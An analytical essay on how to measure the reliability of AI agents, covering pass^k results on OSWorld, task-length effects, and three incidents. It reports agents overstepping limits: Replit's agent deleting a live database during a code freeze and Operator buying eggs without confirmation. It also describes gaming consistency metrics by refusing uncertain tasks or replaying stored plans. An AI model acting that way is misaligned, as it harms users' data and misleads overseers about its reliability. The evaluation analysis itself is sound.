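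In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. GPT-5, running in the Agent S3 scaffold, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed the conditions and measured pass^3.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
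| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after being told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 points after cosmetic changes that did not alter what the tasks required. GPT-5's drop was not statistically significant.

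The researchers used information from the grading scripts to write the clearer instructions. The gains from these instructions suggest that some failures occurred because an instruction could reasonably be read in several ways and the grader accepted only one. A real user might have accepted some of the rejected results. The gains from retries are harder to achieve in real use, because the feedback came from a simulated user who had access to the grading results.

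### Longer tasks and changes over time

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how success depends on task length. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times per task in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

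The ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fourth on the longest (66.7%). Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but Llama was 20 points ahead on the longest.

How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. On a scale that gives partial credit, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. The study also capped each run at 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long runs before they could succeed.

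Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, but the published figures give this mixed support. If a long task is like four short ones in a row, independent errors would reduce a short-task success rate of *p* to $p^4$. For Qwen3 30B, that predicts 33% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and the model achieved only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than $p^4$ at that length. On tasks of five to 30 minutes, about half the models fell below the corresponding prediction, $p^2$.

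Conditions can also change after a test ends, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating it at regular intervals. Small repeat tests are hard to interpret, though. If an agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, a new set of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But that chance would be 45% even at the old rate, so one failure is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

The service behind a model may also become unavailable. In a preliminary test by Khanal and colleagues, two models never responded because their only provider lacked capacity, even though a catalog still listed them.

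### The costs and benefits of varied trajectories

When an agent takes a different route each time, faults are harder to reproduce. If a fault appears in one run in 20, a developer needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. After a fix, the developer needs another 59 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 5%. A stored trajectory helps explain the original failure but can't show that the fix works. Auditors face a similar problem because they can't check every run against one standard procedure.

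Variation can help when something blocks the usual route. Suppose there are two ways to complete a task, and each is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the other. An agent that always takes the same route fails 10% of the time, and retrying doesn't help while that route remains blocked. An agent that chooses at random each time also fails 10% of single attempts, but with three attempts it fails only about 3% of the time. The second agent is less consistent but more useful, provided it can tell when an attempt has failed.

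Experiments don't clearly favor either approach. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using routines unaffected by batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. In a separate test, plans based on earlier runs raised pass^3 for GPT-5 and Kimi but lowered it for Claude.

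They suggest that removing randomness makes it harder for an agent to adapt to small changes in its environment. Their experiments don't test this directly. They removed randomness from one group of models and changed the desktop for another, so no model faced both conditions.

Khanal and colleagues report that some of the strongest models had the most "meltdowns". On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had them in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. They detect a meltdown when the mix of tools in a window of five calls becomes unusually varied. But four different tools in five calls is enough to meet their threshold, and an agent that searches, reads, edits and tests can do that while working normally. The result may partly show that stronger models use a wider range of tools.

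### Whether the measures would have caught known failures

Rabanser and colleagues match three public incidents to their measures and conclude that testing could have identified each weakness before release. They made this judgment in hindsight and did not rerun any of the systems.

A New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. According to the Princeton paper, low outcome consistency would have revealed that the bot answered the same question differently for different users. But The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that when ten journalists asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer. The bot had given another reporter the right answer once. Those 11 answers have an outcome consistency of 0.67, and the ten wrong ones alone would score a perfect 1.

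Repeating the question would have been better at exposing errors in another case. New York City's chatbot told a lawyer that tenants could not withhold rent when a landlord failed to make repairs. Reporters who asked in the same words got two very different responses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), although the city may have changed the bot in the meantime. The Princeton paper also suggests a calibration test, but that requires a set of correct answers, and checking the bot's answers against them would have exposed the errors without any measure of confidence. The city took the bot down in February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

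In the second incident, Operator bought eggs without asking for confirmation. OpenAI already knew about this kind of risk. Its *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards, and a later OpenAI document mentions rerunning the earlier version's confirmation test. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi cites the system card for a serious error rate of 5%, which was reduced by 90% with confirmations. That would leave about one serious error in 200 tasks. Five repeated runs would have only a 2.5% chance of including such an error, so comparing a few trajectories would probably have missed it.

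In the third incident, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. The Princeton paper links this case to harm severity and robustness, not to consistency. The user discovered the deletion on day nine of a project, during a freeze on changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A short test task would not recreate that situation. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent remains unpredictable.

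A fairer test of the claim would score many agents before release and check whether those with poor scores later caused more incidents. It would also need to include agents that caused no incidents, to show how often the measures produce false alarms. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, researchers at Princeton University describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

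### Raising the score without improving the agent

An agent can become more consistent by refusing tasks. Suppose it always passes half the tasks in a test and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others. Its accuracy is 75% and its outcome consistency is 0.5. If its developer makes it refuse every uncertain task, outcome consistency rises to 1, accuracy falls to 50%, and pass^5 falls only from 52% to 50%. Refusing may be the right policy if a person takes over those tasks, so a report should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

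A developer could also store a successful plan for each test task and replay it, which would raise every consistency score without helping on new requests. Testing the agent on fresh variants of the tasks would reveal this. Rabanser and colleagues warn that such gaming could create a false sense of security, and that companies might use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

Weak agents can look stable even when no one is gaming the metric. In the OSWorld test with cosmetic changes, Claude's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, giving it a robustness score of 0.96. Kimi's rose slightly, from 50.8% to 51.6%, so it would score 1 even though it succeeded much less often than Claude.

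Khanal and colleagues divide the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio is 2.60 for MiniMax M2.5 but only 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama fails nearly all the longer tasks. They rightly warn that a low ratio can reflect uniform failure, but they also advise choosing models with a high ratio, which would favor MiniMax over a better model. MiniMax passed 94% of runs on shorter tasks and 83% on longer ones, while a model that passed 94% of both would have a ratio of about 1.

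### Matching measures to decisions

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. For each measure, the table lists a decision it can inform and the other evidence the decision requires.

| Measure | Decision | Other evidence required |
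|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether to look for a fixed set of tasks to keep away from the agent | Accuracy and the success rate on each task |
| pass^k | Whether the agent can work without anyone checking each result | Failure rate on real requests and the harm a failure could cause |
| pass@k | Whether to pay for several attempts | A dependable way to recognize a successful attempt |
| Score spread | How many runs to use when comparing two versions | The smallest difference that matters |
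| Intraclass correlation | Whether one run per task is enough to show which tasks the agent can do | Accuracy, and a task set similar to the intended work |
| Resource consistency | How much room to leave in budgets and time limits | Average cost and the cost of failed runs |
| Action mix | Whether to investigate a change in behavior after an update | Normal variation before the update and a direct check for forbidden actions |
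| Action order | Whether auditors can rely on a standard procedure | The arguments of each action and a list of harmless reorderings |
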